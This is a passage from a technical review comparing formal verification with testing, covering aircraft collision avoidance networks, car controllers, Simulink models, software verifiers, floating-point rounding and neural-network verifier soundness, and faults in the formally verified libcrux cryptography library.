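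A team that ran one batch with changing altitude would have had about a 93% chance of seeing no collisions. By the rule of three, it could then have correctly claimed a failure rate below 2 in a million, since the true rate was about 1 in 21 million. The simulations gave a fair idea of how often collisions happen when starts are random, but they didn't show that an aircraft flying at 964 feet per second could collide. Bak and Tran didn't try a guided search that moves towards near misses, which would probably have done better than random starts.

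One of their counterexamples has the wrapped-angle fault. The intruder was flying at 390 feet per second, while the slowest intruder in any unsafe level-flight simulation was flying at 928. The encounter lasted 159 seconds, and most of it looks normal. At second 142, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°. The intruder was almost directly behind and had hardly moved, but the angle given to the networks had jumped by 360°. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause of the collision. A check of individual outputs could have found that the command changes where the angle wraps, but only the closed-loop search could show that this change can lead to a collision.

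The proof succeeded for a narrower range of speeds. With the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and a grid twice as fine for positions and speeds, the rounded system never reached a collision. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and a finer grid led to the discovery of a collision at 964.1 feet per second in the system with the original networks. The aircraft passed 498.5 feet apart, just close enough to count as a collision.

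Even where the proof succeeded, it has limited practical value. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner. The proof also applies only to the rounded system, so aircraft using the original networks might still collide at these speeds. A developer could build the rounding into the product, and Bak and Tran expect this would usually reduce performance only slightly. Bak and Tran also check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the circle in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the proof to continuous time.

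### A car that accelerates when told to brake

A check over a whole range can also bring out errors in the simulator that testers rely on. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied neural networks that drive a car behind another on a motorway. They began with a rule rather than a network. If both cars brake, the one behind must be able to stop before it reaches the one ahead:

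x₁ + v₁²/(2b₁) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2b₂).

Here x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the car behind, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. The deceleration b₁ is the minimum the car behind can count on when braking, and b₂ is the maximum the car ahead can reach. Using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix decisions with continuous motion, they proved that a car whose controller always leaves this much room to brake never hits the car ahead, however long it drives.

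Because of that proof, a verifier can check single decisions instead of whole journeys. For every permitted state in which the rule holds, it can check whether the network's chosen action keeps the car safe until the next decision.

Both networks checked were unsafe. Checking the first took 3.6 hours, and 538 of its unsafe cases ended in a crash in the simulator's default traffic. In one of these, braking would have prevented the crash. A revised network had 4,852 such cases.

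Part of the problem was that the simulator didn't match its written specification. In the specification, the "brake" command slows the car down, but in the simulator's default configuration it only lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15, and so would still speed up. Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks with a working brake before they could start the check. More test drives in the same simulator might not have exposed the mismatch, because the original networks had learned to drive with the brake as it was.

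### Steering through fog that nobody drove in

Test drives usually cover a few fixed conditions, such as clear weather and thick fog. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used a formal check to look for steering failures between those conditions. They trained small neural networks to steer a car from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator, at a constant 20 miles per hour on two roads, a highway and an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network in clear weather only and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. They then drove every network in every condition. A drive failed if any part of the car left its lane, which had 0.67 m of room on each side of the car.

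For the formal check, they captured pairs of images from the same points on the road, one clear and one in fog, for example, and blended them:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), for s from 0 to 1.

This leaves the verifier with one unknown, the strength s, instead of the thousands of numbers in an image. Bound propagation then calculates a limit on how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues split the range of s into 16 pieces at each point to keep the bounds tight.

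They also had to decide how large a steering error is dangerous. At speed v, a steering error Δ that lasts for T seconds moves the car sideways by about

v²T²Δ/(2L),

where L is the distance between the axles. They set T at 1.85 seconds, a value fitted to laps on the highway. An error of 0.84 degrees then uses up the 0.67 m of room. They compared this limit with the average error along the road, because brief errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. An earlier version used the worst single image instead, and rejected networks that drove well.

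On the highway, the formal verdict matched the drives in all six cases with a disturbance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ghalan and colleagues had chosen their criterion using that road. On the arterial road, the verdict matched in four of six cases. The table gives the steering error in the four most informative cases as a multiple of the limit.

| Network and condition on the arterial road | Full strength | Worst single strength | Worst case if strength varies along the road | Result when driven at full strength |
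|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in clear conditions, fog | 0.69 | 1.01 (at s = 0.41) | Not needed | Left the lane |
| Trained in clear conditions, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 (at s = 0.60) | Not needed | Left the lane |
| Trained in all four, fog | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1.18 | Stayed in the lane |
| Trained in all four, night | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1.21 | Stayed in the lane |

The verifier would have passed the first two cases if it had checked only the full-strength images, but both exceeded the limit when it included the intermediate strengths. Ordinary driving also caught these failures, because the car left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun, though nobody drove it at the intermediate strengths.

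Ghalan and colleagues say that the intermediate strengths explain the failed laps, but this is hard to accept because the network never receives an image at 41% strength during a lap in full-strength fog. At full strength, the car left its lane even though the calculated error was well within the limit, so the calculation did not capture the cause of the failure. Averaging along the road may have hidden a large error at one bend, or the car may have drifted to positions where nobody had captured an image. The fog result is also marginal. The limit depends on the square of T, so assuming 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85 would bring 1.01 below 1.

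It is also unclear whether the blended images resemble any real weather. A 41% blend is like a double exposure of a clear road and a foggy one, and thin fog may look different or affect the network differently. Even images that look alike can affect the network differently. Ghalan and colleagues first used a standard formula for fog, which produced images much like the simulator's, but they dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to those images than to the simulator's. They plan to test the predicted failures in driving runs.

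The last two rows describe a single network, which drove cleanly both in fog and at night. No single strength pushed it over the limit. The formal check let the strength vary across 133 points along the road, and it rejected the network because some patterns of variation do exceed the limit. Ghalan and colleagues found actual patterns that do so, which means the rejection wasn't a false alarm caused by loose bounds. The simulator applies the same fog to the whole road, so no lap could reproduce these patterns. Real fog does come in patches, but they are very unlikely to match the worst case at every point.

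Ten possible strengths at each of the 133 points give 10¹³³ combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues present as far more than anyone could drive or sample. This number makes the formal check look more powerful than it is, because the worst combination can be found without trying them all. An average is largest when each of its terms is largest, so it is enough to find the worst strength at each point separately, which takes 1,330 runs of the network on blended images. The formal bound adds certainty about the strengths between those ten.

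### A comparison that testing won

The 2019 Simulink study by Nejati and colleagues is older but covers a wider range of systems. Engineers use Simulink, a block-diagram language, to design and simulate control systems. An aerospace and defence company supplied 11 models with 92 requirements. The company had planted faults in the models, based on mistakes it had seen before, and it uses the models to evaluate tools that vendors want to sell it.

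The testing program used a guided search. For example, if the requirement was that a quantity must never fall below zero, a run's score was the lowest value the quantity reached. The program started from a random input, altered it slightly, kept the change if the score fell, and repeated this up to 150 times. Nejati and colleagues ran the search 30 times for each requirement. The formal checker was QVTrace, a commercial tool that looks for proofs by k-induction and for counterexamples by bounded model checking. Two of the paper's authors worked for the company that makes QVTrace, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

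| Model | Requirements | Violations found by testing | Violations found by the checker | Proved by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft autopilot | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two connected tanks | 32 | 11 | 3 | 19 |
| Regulator | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| State machine for switching to autopilot | 13 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Rotation calculations | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Small neural network | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five other models | 16 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
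| Total | 92 | 40 | 23 | 41 |

Testing found every violation that the checker, QVTrace, found, and 17 that it missed. Five of those 17 were in the autopilot model, which simulates a whole aircraft in wind and which QVTrace could not translate into logic. QVTrace could translate a simplified version with no wind and with stepwise calculations in place of some continuous ones, but checking that version can't settle a requirement that depends on wind.

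The other 12 needed more time steps than bounded model checking could cover. Eight were in the tank model, where the liquid rises slowly and violations appear after roughly 500 to 1,000 steps. For most of the tank requirements it couldn't settle, the checker got no further than about 90 steps. When Nejati and colleagues made the tanks smaller and moved the sensors closer together, the same violations happened sooner and the checker found all 11. For three of the 12, in two models with difficult arithmetic, it couldn't complete even one step.

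The state machine gave the opposite result. The checker found all six violations, taking 0.18 seconds each on average. Testing also found all six, but each one turned up in only 1 to 12 of the 30 searches, and two turned up only once. With a single search for each requirement, testing would have found about one of the six on average. One likely reason is that a true-or-false condition has no near misses, so the score stays the same until the condition changes and can't guide the search.

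The checker was also much faster than the test searches when it could reach an answer. It took an average of 0.63 seconds to find a proof and 2.19 seconds to find a violation, while a single test search took almost six minutes. All the searches together add up to about 12 days of computing, though they could run in parallel. The checker sometimes ran for hours before failing, up to a maximum of 2.6 hours.

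Nobody knows how many faults the models contain, so testing may have missed some too. Together, the two methods settled 81 of the 92 requirements. Six of the remaining 11 were in the autopilot.

### Finding bugs in C programs

Newer and much larger comparisons exist for ordinary software. Beyer and Lemberger's *Six years later* (2025) combined the 2023 results of SV-COMP, the contest for software verifiers, with those of its counterpart for test generators. The comparison covered 1,173 programs, each with a known bug, and every tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The two best test generators, VeriFuzz and FuSeBMC, found 964 and 939 of the bugs, while the best model checker, PeSCo, found 667. In Beyer and Lemberger's earlier comparison of six test generators with four model checkers, *Software Verification* (2017), the model checkers had done better.

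Both leading test generators combine bounded model checking with fuzzing, which runs a program on very large numbers of automatically varied inputs, so the new result is not a win for testing alone. Most of the gap comes from one group of 494 programs translated from hardware designs, in which VeriFuzz found 319 bugs and PeSCo found 109. On the other 679 programs, the scores were much closer, at 645 for VeriFuzz and 558 for PeSCo.

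A tool's set-up can matter as much as its method. VeriFuzz and ESBMC-kind both entered both contests. VeriFuzz found 964 bugs as a test generator but only 615 as a model checker, while ESBMC-kind found 352 as a test generator and 660 as a model checker. Pooling the findings of all the tools added only a few bugs, in 5 of 13 categories, because almost every tool already combines several methods. Since every program in the comparison had a bug, the comparison did not measure the model checkers' ability to prove that a program has none.

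The model checkers' reports were also harder to use. The contest confirmed only 475 of PeSCo's 667 reported bugs by running the program, probably because many of the reports left out the input values needed to reproduce the failure.

Combining the methods can help even when nobody can read the system's code. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) studied a technique that infers a state machine from a system's responses, checks it against a property, and runs any counterexample on the real system. If the counterexample is a false alarm, the tool uses it to improve the state machine, much as Sharma and Wehrheim did with their decision trees. Testing without this loop found bugs for about 70% of the properties, but did so in every repeat of the experiment for only about a quarter of those properties. The combined technique was far better at finding bugs deep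 in a system's behaviour.

### Which systems suit which method

Formal checking has its clearest advantage when failures are rare and the system has few inputs. The aircraft search had to cover only five continuous variables: the relative position in two directions, one heading and two speeds. Each additional variable would multiply the number of grid cells. If the intruder could turn too, the search would have to follow several possible causes at each step backwards instead of one, so it would branch much faster. Letting the intruder turn hardly slows a simulation.

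The time a fault takes to appear matters just as much. A simulation of 1,000 steps takes about ten times as long as one of 100, but the running time of bounded model checking can grow much faster than that. Testing is therefore better suited to slow physical processes, such as filling a tank. Formal verification loses this disadvantage if someone first works out a rule that, whenever it holds at one step, also holds at the next. Prebet and colleagues had such a rule, so their result covers journeys of any length.

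Guided testing also needs a measure of how close it is to a violation. Temperatures, distances and liquid levels provide one because they change gradually. Logic made of modes, flags and switches provides much less guidance, but solvers handle that kind of logic best.

Formal verification also requires a tool that can process the model. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes that whether formal methods can be used often depends on the type of network and on how complicated the system and its possible disturbances are. Testing handles complicated systems better, but its conclusions depend on how well the sampled conditions represent real ones. Engineers are more likely to rely on testing when a system involves third-party code or continuous physics, as they did with the autopilot.

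The choice also depends on whether engineers expect to find a fault. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification (2026)*, a survey, points out that searching for one failing path is easier than proving that none exists, and requires fewer assumptions about the system. For an early design that probably has faults, a good search may be all that is worth running. Once searches stop finding faults, only a proof can show whether any remain. Nejati and colleagues recommend running a checker first if it can read the model, because it is very quick when it works, and then testing whatever it leaves undecided.

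## Does a proof about the mathematics hold for the program that runs?

Most of the proofs described so far assume arithmetic without rounding, including the proof that the Paparazzi autopilot's mathematical functions never divide by zero. Real processors round nearly every result, and a verified routine usually runs inside a larger program that nobody has verified. Either the rounding or the unverified code can make a program violate a property that was correctly proved about its mathematics.

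### How computers round

A floating-point number has the form s × 2ᵉ, where s and e are whole numbers with a limited number of bits. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, s has 24 significant bits, and in double precision it has 53. The numbers a format can represent are close together near zero and further apart as they grow. In single precision, neighbouring numbers differ by about 0.000002 near 20 and by 2 just above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million).

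When an exact result falls between two neighbours, the processor normally picks the nearer one, and a tie goes to the one whose last bit is 0. The computed result of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing a and b is then

(exact result) × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where u is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) for single precision and 2⁻⁵³ for double. This holds as long as the result is not too large for the format or extremely close to zero.

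Rounding makes the order of addition matter. In double precision, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 are consecutive representable numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between them and rounds to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Exact addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms doesn't change the sum, but floating-point addition is not.

Rounding does little harm to the braking formula. It never reverses the order of two numbers, and the result of every operation in either line grows with speed, so the computed distance, like the exact one, can't fall as speed increases along a line. This assumes that the program uses the same instructions for every speed. Each term goes through at most three roundings, so the error in the distance is at most about 3uD. In single precision, that is less than 0.03 millimetres at 40 metres per second.

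### Conditioning and stability

Other calculations can have much larger errors, for two separate reasons. Conditioning describes how much a problem magnifies small errors in its inputs, whatever program solves it. On a hill, the formula for braking distance has μ − s in its denominator, where μ is the grip and s the gradient. With a grip of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.09, raising the grip by 1% raises μ − s by 10%, and the braking distance from 10 metres per second drops from 510 m to 464 m. With a grip of 0.3 and a gradient of 0.1, raising the grip by 1% raises μ − s by only 1.5%. The condition number measures this magnification, and is about 10 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. More precise arithmetic can't make up for an uncertain measurement of the grip.

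Stability describes how much error the algorithm adds. Suppose a parking system needs the speed at which a car can stop within d metres. Solving d = 0.7v + v²/14 for v gives

v = √(24.01 + 14d) − 4.9.

The problem is well conditioned, because over short distances a 1% error in d changes v by about 1%. But take a calculator that keeps four significant digits and a distance of one centimetre. The formula gives 4.914 − 4.9 = 0.014 metres per second, and the right answer is 0.01426. The subtraction removed the leading digits and left an error of nearly 2%. An equivalent formula avoids the subtraction,

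v = 14d/(√(24.01 + 14d) + 4.9),

and gives 0.01427 on the same calculator. A proof in exact arithmetic can't tell these two formulas apart.

For a sum, the error bound takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a program adds x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in some order. Each addition multiplies its result by a factor 1 + δ, and no number goes through more than n − 1 additions on its way to the total. The computed sum is therefore

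x₁(1 + θ₁) + … + xₙ(1 + θₙ), where |θᵢ| ≤ (1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1.

For any ordinary n, the limit on θᵢ is very close to (n − 1)u. Subtracting the true sum leaves

|error| ≤ (n − 1)u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), very nearly.

Dividing both sides by the size of the true sum turns this into a relative error of at most (n − 1)u times

(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)/|x₁ + … + xₙ|,

which is the condition number of the sum. For positive numbers it is 1, so adding a thousand of them in single precision gives a relative error of at most 0.006%. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, and the bound allows an error of about 4 in a sum whose true value is 1.

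### Ways to account for rounding

A checker that calculates with intervals can round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. With four digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.3333 to 0.3334, which contains the exact value. This outward rounding prevents the checker's own rounding errors from invalidating its proof about the exact mathematics.

Automated rounding-error analysis deals with the program's arithmetic instead. The tool gives each operation its own unknown δ between −u and u, and calculates how strongly each δ affects the final result. It then finds the largest total effect over the whole range of inputs, with an allowance for products of several δs. Applying this method by hand gives the limit of 3uD for the braking formula. If a property holds in exact arithmetic by a margin larger than the error bound, it also holds in the program.

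Some programs use fixed-point arithmetic instead of floating-point. It stores every value as a whole number of equal steps, for example steps of 1/65,536. Addition is exact unless the total goes out of range, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Each multiplication is off by at most half a step, and a sum of 512 rounded products is off by at most 0.004. However, the range is narrow. With 32 bits and this step, nothing above about 32,768 fits. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks with bounded rounding error as a way to get proofs that hold for the running system.

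Programmers can check some functions without a theory of rounding by testing every possible input. A function of one single-precision argument has 2³² possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion, which a computer can test in about seven minutes at ten million runs a second. For a function such as sine, programmers can compare every result with a more precise calculation and record the largest error. The test covers the compiler and processor as well as the formula, but only the ones used in the test, so a new mathematical library or another type of processor requires a new run. As with the braking formula, adding a second input of the same kind creates too many combinations to test.

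### Sound in theory, unsound in practice

None of this guarantees that a neural-network verifier's result applies to the network people use. Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it verifies holds for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if every such property holds for the deployed network, with its actual number format, hardware, software and order of operations. On a graphics processor that adds numbers in parallel, the order can vary between runs, so the same input can produce several outputs, and the property has to hold for all of them.

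A sum of three constants is enough to prove that these two meanings differ. In double precision, a verifier that uses interval arithmetic to compute (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gets the true sum, 2⁵³ + 2, for both ends of the range, because every step is exact. But a deployed program that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time rounds back to 2⁵³ after each addition, so its answer of 2⁵³ lies outside the verifier's range. Neural networks have the same problem because every neuron calculates a sum. Linear bounds such as CROWN's don't help, because for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic.

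Intervals work if the verifier follows the program's order of operations and number format. At each step, outward rounding moves the ends of the range at least as far as the program's rounding moves its value, so the value stays inside. When the order is unknown, the verifier would need the orders that give the smallest and largest totals. For example, adding 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25 from the largest down gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding them from the smallest up gives 2⁵³ + 4. Sorting the numbers doesn't always find the extreme orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard. A verifier can avoid that search by using the error bound for sums, which covers every order, but this widens its ranges.

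To see whether this matters for real tools, Szász and colleagues altered a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added components that respond to features of the arithmetic, such as its precision or the order of addition, and make the network give wrong answers in some environments. This switch does not depend on the input images. One altered network got 98.11% of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

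They then ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on 100 images. A practically sound verifier should not have confirmed any of the altered networks' answers as robust.

| Altered network | Environments in which it misbehaved | Verifier set-ups that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to precision | Either 32-bit or 64-bit, depending on the version | 0 of 10 |
| Responds to order, easiest to catch | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
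| Responds to order, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Responds to order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The verifiers included β-CROWN, on which the contest winner α,β-CROWN builds. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck, since those tools have no general guarantee either. The failures on precision are the most serious, because teams often train a network in one format and deploy it in another. The last row is weaker evidence because that network never misbehaved in any environment the researchers tried, so the verifiers missed misbehaviour that was possible only in principle. All of these networks were designed to deceive a verifier, so the results matter most to a buyer who receives a network and a proof from a supplier they don't trust.

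Earlier attacks had narrower targets. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), found inputs that proved two verifiers wrong, but according to Szász and colleagues their method works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in a verifier's optimisation software. When Szász and colleagues repeated that attack, it produced wrong results in three of the eight set-ups that could run it.

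Another approach is to verify the network's actual code, including its number formats. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests how well general software verifiers do this, after earlier attempts gave mixed results.

### A repair that includes the rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) offers the most direct repair so far, for a quick kind of robustness check. A classifier gives each class a score, and its margin is the winning class's lead over a rival. The check uses a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how much the margin can change for each unit of change in the input. If the margin over every rival is greater than Lε, moving the input by a distance of up to ε cannot change the answer.

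An existing checker of this kind has its own formal proof and calculates in exact fractions. It also overestimates L, but Murray found that this doesn't compensate for the network's rounding errors. In three single-precision image classifiers, a search found pairs of inputs that the network classifies differently although the checker had declared one of them robust. The distances were tiny, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At distances used in practice, such as 0.3 for images of digits, the search found no false certificate for any ordinary test image.

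The results changed when Murray altered the weights so that large quantities cancelled in exact arithmetic but their rounding errors remained. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The checker certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For two other classifiers, at least 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of the certificates were false. The exact-arithmetic checker cannot detect the change because it does not account for rounding.

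Murray's repair requires more of the margin:

margin − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the input itself, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. The check needs both because L applies only to exact arithmetic. The argument goes from the computed margin to the exact margin at the first input, uses L to bound the exact margin at the other input, and then uses that to bound the computed margin there. Both error bounds are calculated layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error from earlier layers by at most a known factor and adds a bounded rounding error of its own. The method also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format, because the error bounds don't hold if one does.

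The error bound for each layer is a version of the bound for sums, so it holds for any order of addition, but it depends heavily on the number format. A neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a digit image adds 784 products. The relative error factor for this sum is 0.005% in single precision and 47% in a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits. In the 16-bit format, the accumulated bound becomes too large to certify anything useful.

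The new checker rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. Its extra requirements ruled out few valid certificates, except on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Murray recovered most of the lost certificates by also running the network in double precision. The proof then uses the result of a behavioural test, the measured difference between the two runs. Adding this difference to the proved error bound for double precision gives a much tighter limit on the single-precision error than theory alone.

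The repair covers fairly simple networks, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next and activation functions such as ReLU add no rounding of their own. Murray checked the theorems with a proof assistant for one order of addition and relied on a textbook result for the others. However, the checker that people run is a separate Python program that nobody has verified.

### Unverified code around a verified core

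Cryptography shows how a proof can fail to protect a running program even when there are no rounding errors, because it works with whole numbers. Since November 2025, there has been a dispute over libcrux, a library from the Paris company Cryspen that was advertised as formally verified. Two of its main components implement ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages that are meant to resist quantum computers.

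The engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that the library produced different keys and signatures on two computers from the same starting value. Both had Arm processors, but one lacked an instruction that speeds up the hash function SHA-3. On such machines, the library used fallback code that nobody had verified. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), the fallback passed on incorrect arguments, so the library calculated wrong hashes, wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. A proof about the code that called the instruction did not help, because it assumed the instruction's behaviour.

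In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reported more faults in libcrux and a related Cryspen package, among them the first three below:

- One package left out a check, required by its standard, that a shared secret isn't zero. An attacker could exploit this to make the secret predictable.
- A message counter had 32 bits, and the program compared it with a limit of 2⁹⁶ − 1, which it could never reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would return to zero and reuse values that must never repeat.
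- A step in key generation ran twice, which reduced 256 random bits to 251.
- A verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but the unverified code around it responded by crashing the program. Symbolic Software found this fault later, in another package, and added it in March.

The counter is an example of a branch that never runs, which a solver could have found at once. The debug build would stop with an error when the counter overflowed, while the release build would carry on.

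Cryspen replied a week after the February report with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by its co-founder, Bhargavan (2026). Bhargavan took responsibility for the faulty fallback and explained that the modern Arm machines used for testing never ran that code. Bhargavan also argued that proofs remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library, so testers can concentrate on the rest. An older library, HACL*, has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications behind the proofs, but users more often found bugs in the small unverified part. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

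Symbolic Software responded with three faults in the ML-KEM proofs. Two were mistakes in the specification. One of these used the wrong rounding constant, so a function that should return 0 for an input of 0 returned 832. The third was a supporting statement that any number from 0 to 4,095 fits into a single bit. Cryspen's tool would have rejected that statement if it had been checked, but the default settings skipped the proofs in slow modules, and no automated run ever enabled them. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as fully verified.

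In all three cases the running code was correct, so Bhargavan's statement still holds if "code" means only the program that users run. But the proofs did not ensure that the code was correct. The tool had accepted them without checking, and a complete check would have compared the code with the wrong specification.

The number of known faults has since grown. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine, a mismatch in byte order between two versions of the code, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which has a commercial interest in the criticism because it has released a competitor to one of the Cryspen packages. However, the faults are easy to check, and a vulnerability record from August 2026 lists several as fixed. Since February 2026, Cryspen's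 policy has been to issue a public advisory for every release that fixes a bug. In June, Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering to a new company, CE Labs.

The number of faults that escaped verification doesn't show how many verification prevented. Positive Technologies' *Apple has published the formal verification results for its implementations* reports that engineers from Apple and Galois found a missing step in an early version of Apple's ML-DSA code while verifying it, which ordinary tests had not caught. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but says the two projects differ in how well they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically.

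According to a summary on dotat.at, an earlier study of verified distributed systems found the same pattern, with most of the bugs located where verified and unverified parts met. Eleven were in the layer that interacts with the operating system. For example, some programs didn't handle every error code the system could return, and others crashed when a data packet was larger than the proof had assumed.

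### Tests that a proof still needs

These failures suggest that a verified program needs at least one test for each assumption behind its proof, chosen so that the test would fail if the assumption were false.

| Assumption behind the proof | Test that could expose a mistake |
|---|---|
| The device uses the declared number format | On the device itself, run calculations whose results depend on the format |
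| Changes in the order of addition stay within the error bound | Compare outputs across batch sizes and processors |
| A fallback does the same as the instruction it replaces | Run both on the same inputs |
| The surrounding code handles every error | Send malformed inputs through the whole program |
| Counters and inputs stay in range | Start the release build just below each limit and step past it |
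| The tool really checked the proofs | Insert a false statement and see whether the build fails |

The first step is to test the program on the hardware it will run on. Cryspen already had standard test cases with known answers, and the faulty fallback would probably have failed them immediately on a machine without the special instruction. If a product must run on many kinds of device, testers can also force each fallback to run on a machine that doesn't need it. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0212* records a later fault in another libcrux package that again affected only Arm processors, where two basic operations sometimes returned wrong results.

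Comparing two implementations of the same computation can reveal faults even when the correct output is unknown. Two versions of a cryptographic routine must agree on every bit, so any difference means at least one of them is faulty. Neural networks need a tolerance, because two correct versions can add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results from rounding. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each type of operation, using both theoretical error bounds and errors measured in practice, and traces a disagreement to a single operation. A tolerance can hide a real fault if it is too loose and raise false alarms if it is too tight. Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness when both versions follow the same faulty specification.

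Specifications can also be used for testing. Evaluating Cryspen's decompression formula at 0 would have exposed the wrong constant without any proof. Cryspen also wrote formal specifications for parts of Rust's standard library, which the company depends on, and tested the library against them. It found and fixed bugs in the functions that give access to special processor instructions.

A proof about the mathematics stays valid when the company buys new processors or updates its compiler, but the team has to rerun the tests in the table after every such change, even if nobody has touched the verified code.

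## How are tests and proofs combined into one argument?

A proof can extend the results of a few tests to every input, even if it is too weak to show on its own that a program gives the right answers. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013), in *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software*, did this for software that converts a sensor's signal into a reading such as a temperature. They proved only that the reading never falls as the signal rises, and used tests to check its accuracy.

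### Bounding the error between tests

Let f be the program and g the function it is meant to calculate, and suppose that neither ever falls as its input rises. Testers run the program at two inputs, a and b, and find it correct at both. For any input x between them, f(x) and g(x) both lie between g(a) and g(b), so

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ g(b) − g(a).

The program may still be wrong at x, but its error can't exceed the difference between the two tested outputs. If the tests accept answers within a tolerance e, the limit grows by e.

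The repaired braking formula, which takes the larger of two rising lines, is a suitable g. Suppose a programmer implements it as a table of stored distances, and tests at 20 and 21 metres per second return the correct 42.57 m and 46.20 m. If a proof shows that the code never returns a shorter distance for a higher speed, its answer at any speed between those two is wrong by at most 3.63 m. Without that proof, a mistyped entry could make the program return 4 m at 20.5 metres per second, and both tests would still pass.

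Closer tests give a tighter limit. The most economical choice is to space the correct outputs evenly, which takes 1 + 1/r tests for an accuracy of r, expressed as a fraction of the full output range. An accuracy of 1% therefore takes 101 tests. If testers space the inputs evenly instead, they need

1 + (1/r) × (steepest slope of g)/(average slope of g).

For the braking formula, limiting the error to 1 m takes 145 tests spaced by distance or about 267 spaced by speed. These numbers don't depend on how finely the sensor measures speed.

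Bishop and colleagues tried the method on a commercial alarm unit that they were assessing for nuclear power stations. Its software, about 12,000 lines of C, converts a plant signal into a reading and operates a relay when the reading passes a limit. They wanted to show that the conversion is accurate to within 1%. The proof took 15 days and the tests took one day. Because the tests were automated, testing to a resolution of 0.1% would have taken about as long.

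The proof took so long partly because the tool's specification language couldn't compare two runs of the same function. Bishop and colleagues therefore wrote an extra function that runs the conversion on two inputs and subtracts the results, and proved that the difference is never negative. They estimate that checking the code by hand would have taken two days and given less confidence. One function had over 1,000 lines, so they extracted the part that matters for one type of device, proved some steps with the tool and argued the others by hand. The 1% guarantee therefore depends on those manual steps being correct.

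Even so, this was much less work than proving the software correct. That would have required a formal specification of every function, while "never reverses" is a one-line property that is the same for all of them.

The number of tests grows rapidly as inputs are added. The program has to be free of reversals in each input separately, and if one input needs k tests, n similar inputs need roughly (nk)ⁿ. With k at 101, two inputs need about 41,000 tests and three need 28 million. Some common functions need far fewer. For a filter that averages successive readings, the tests for a single reading are enough. If a proof shows that a function of one input is a straight line, two tests determine it.

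### Proving first and testing what is left

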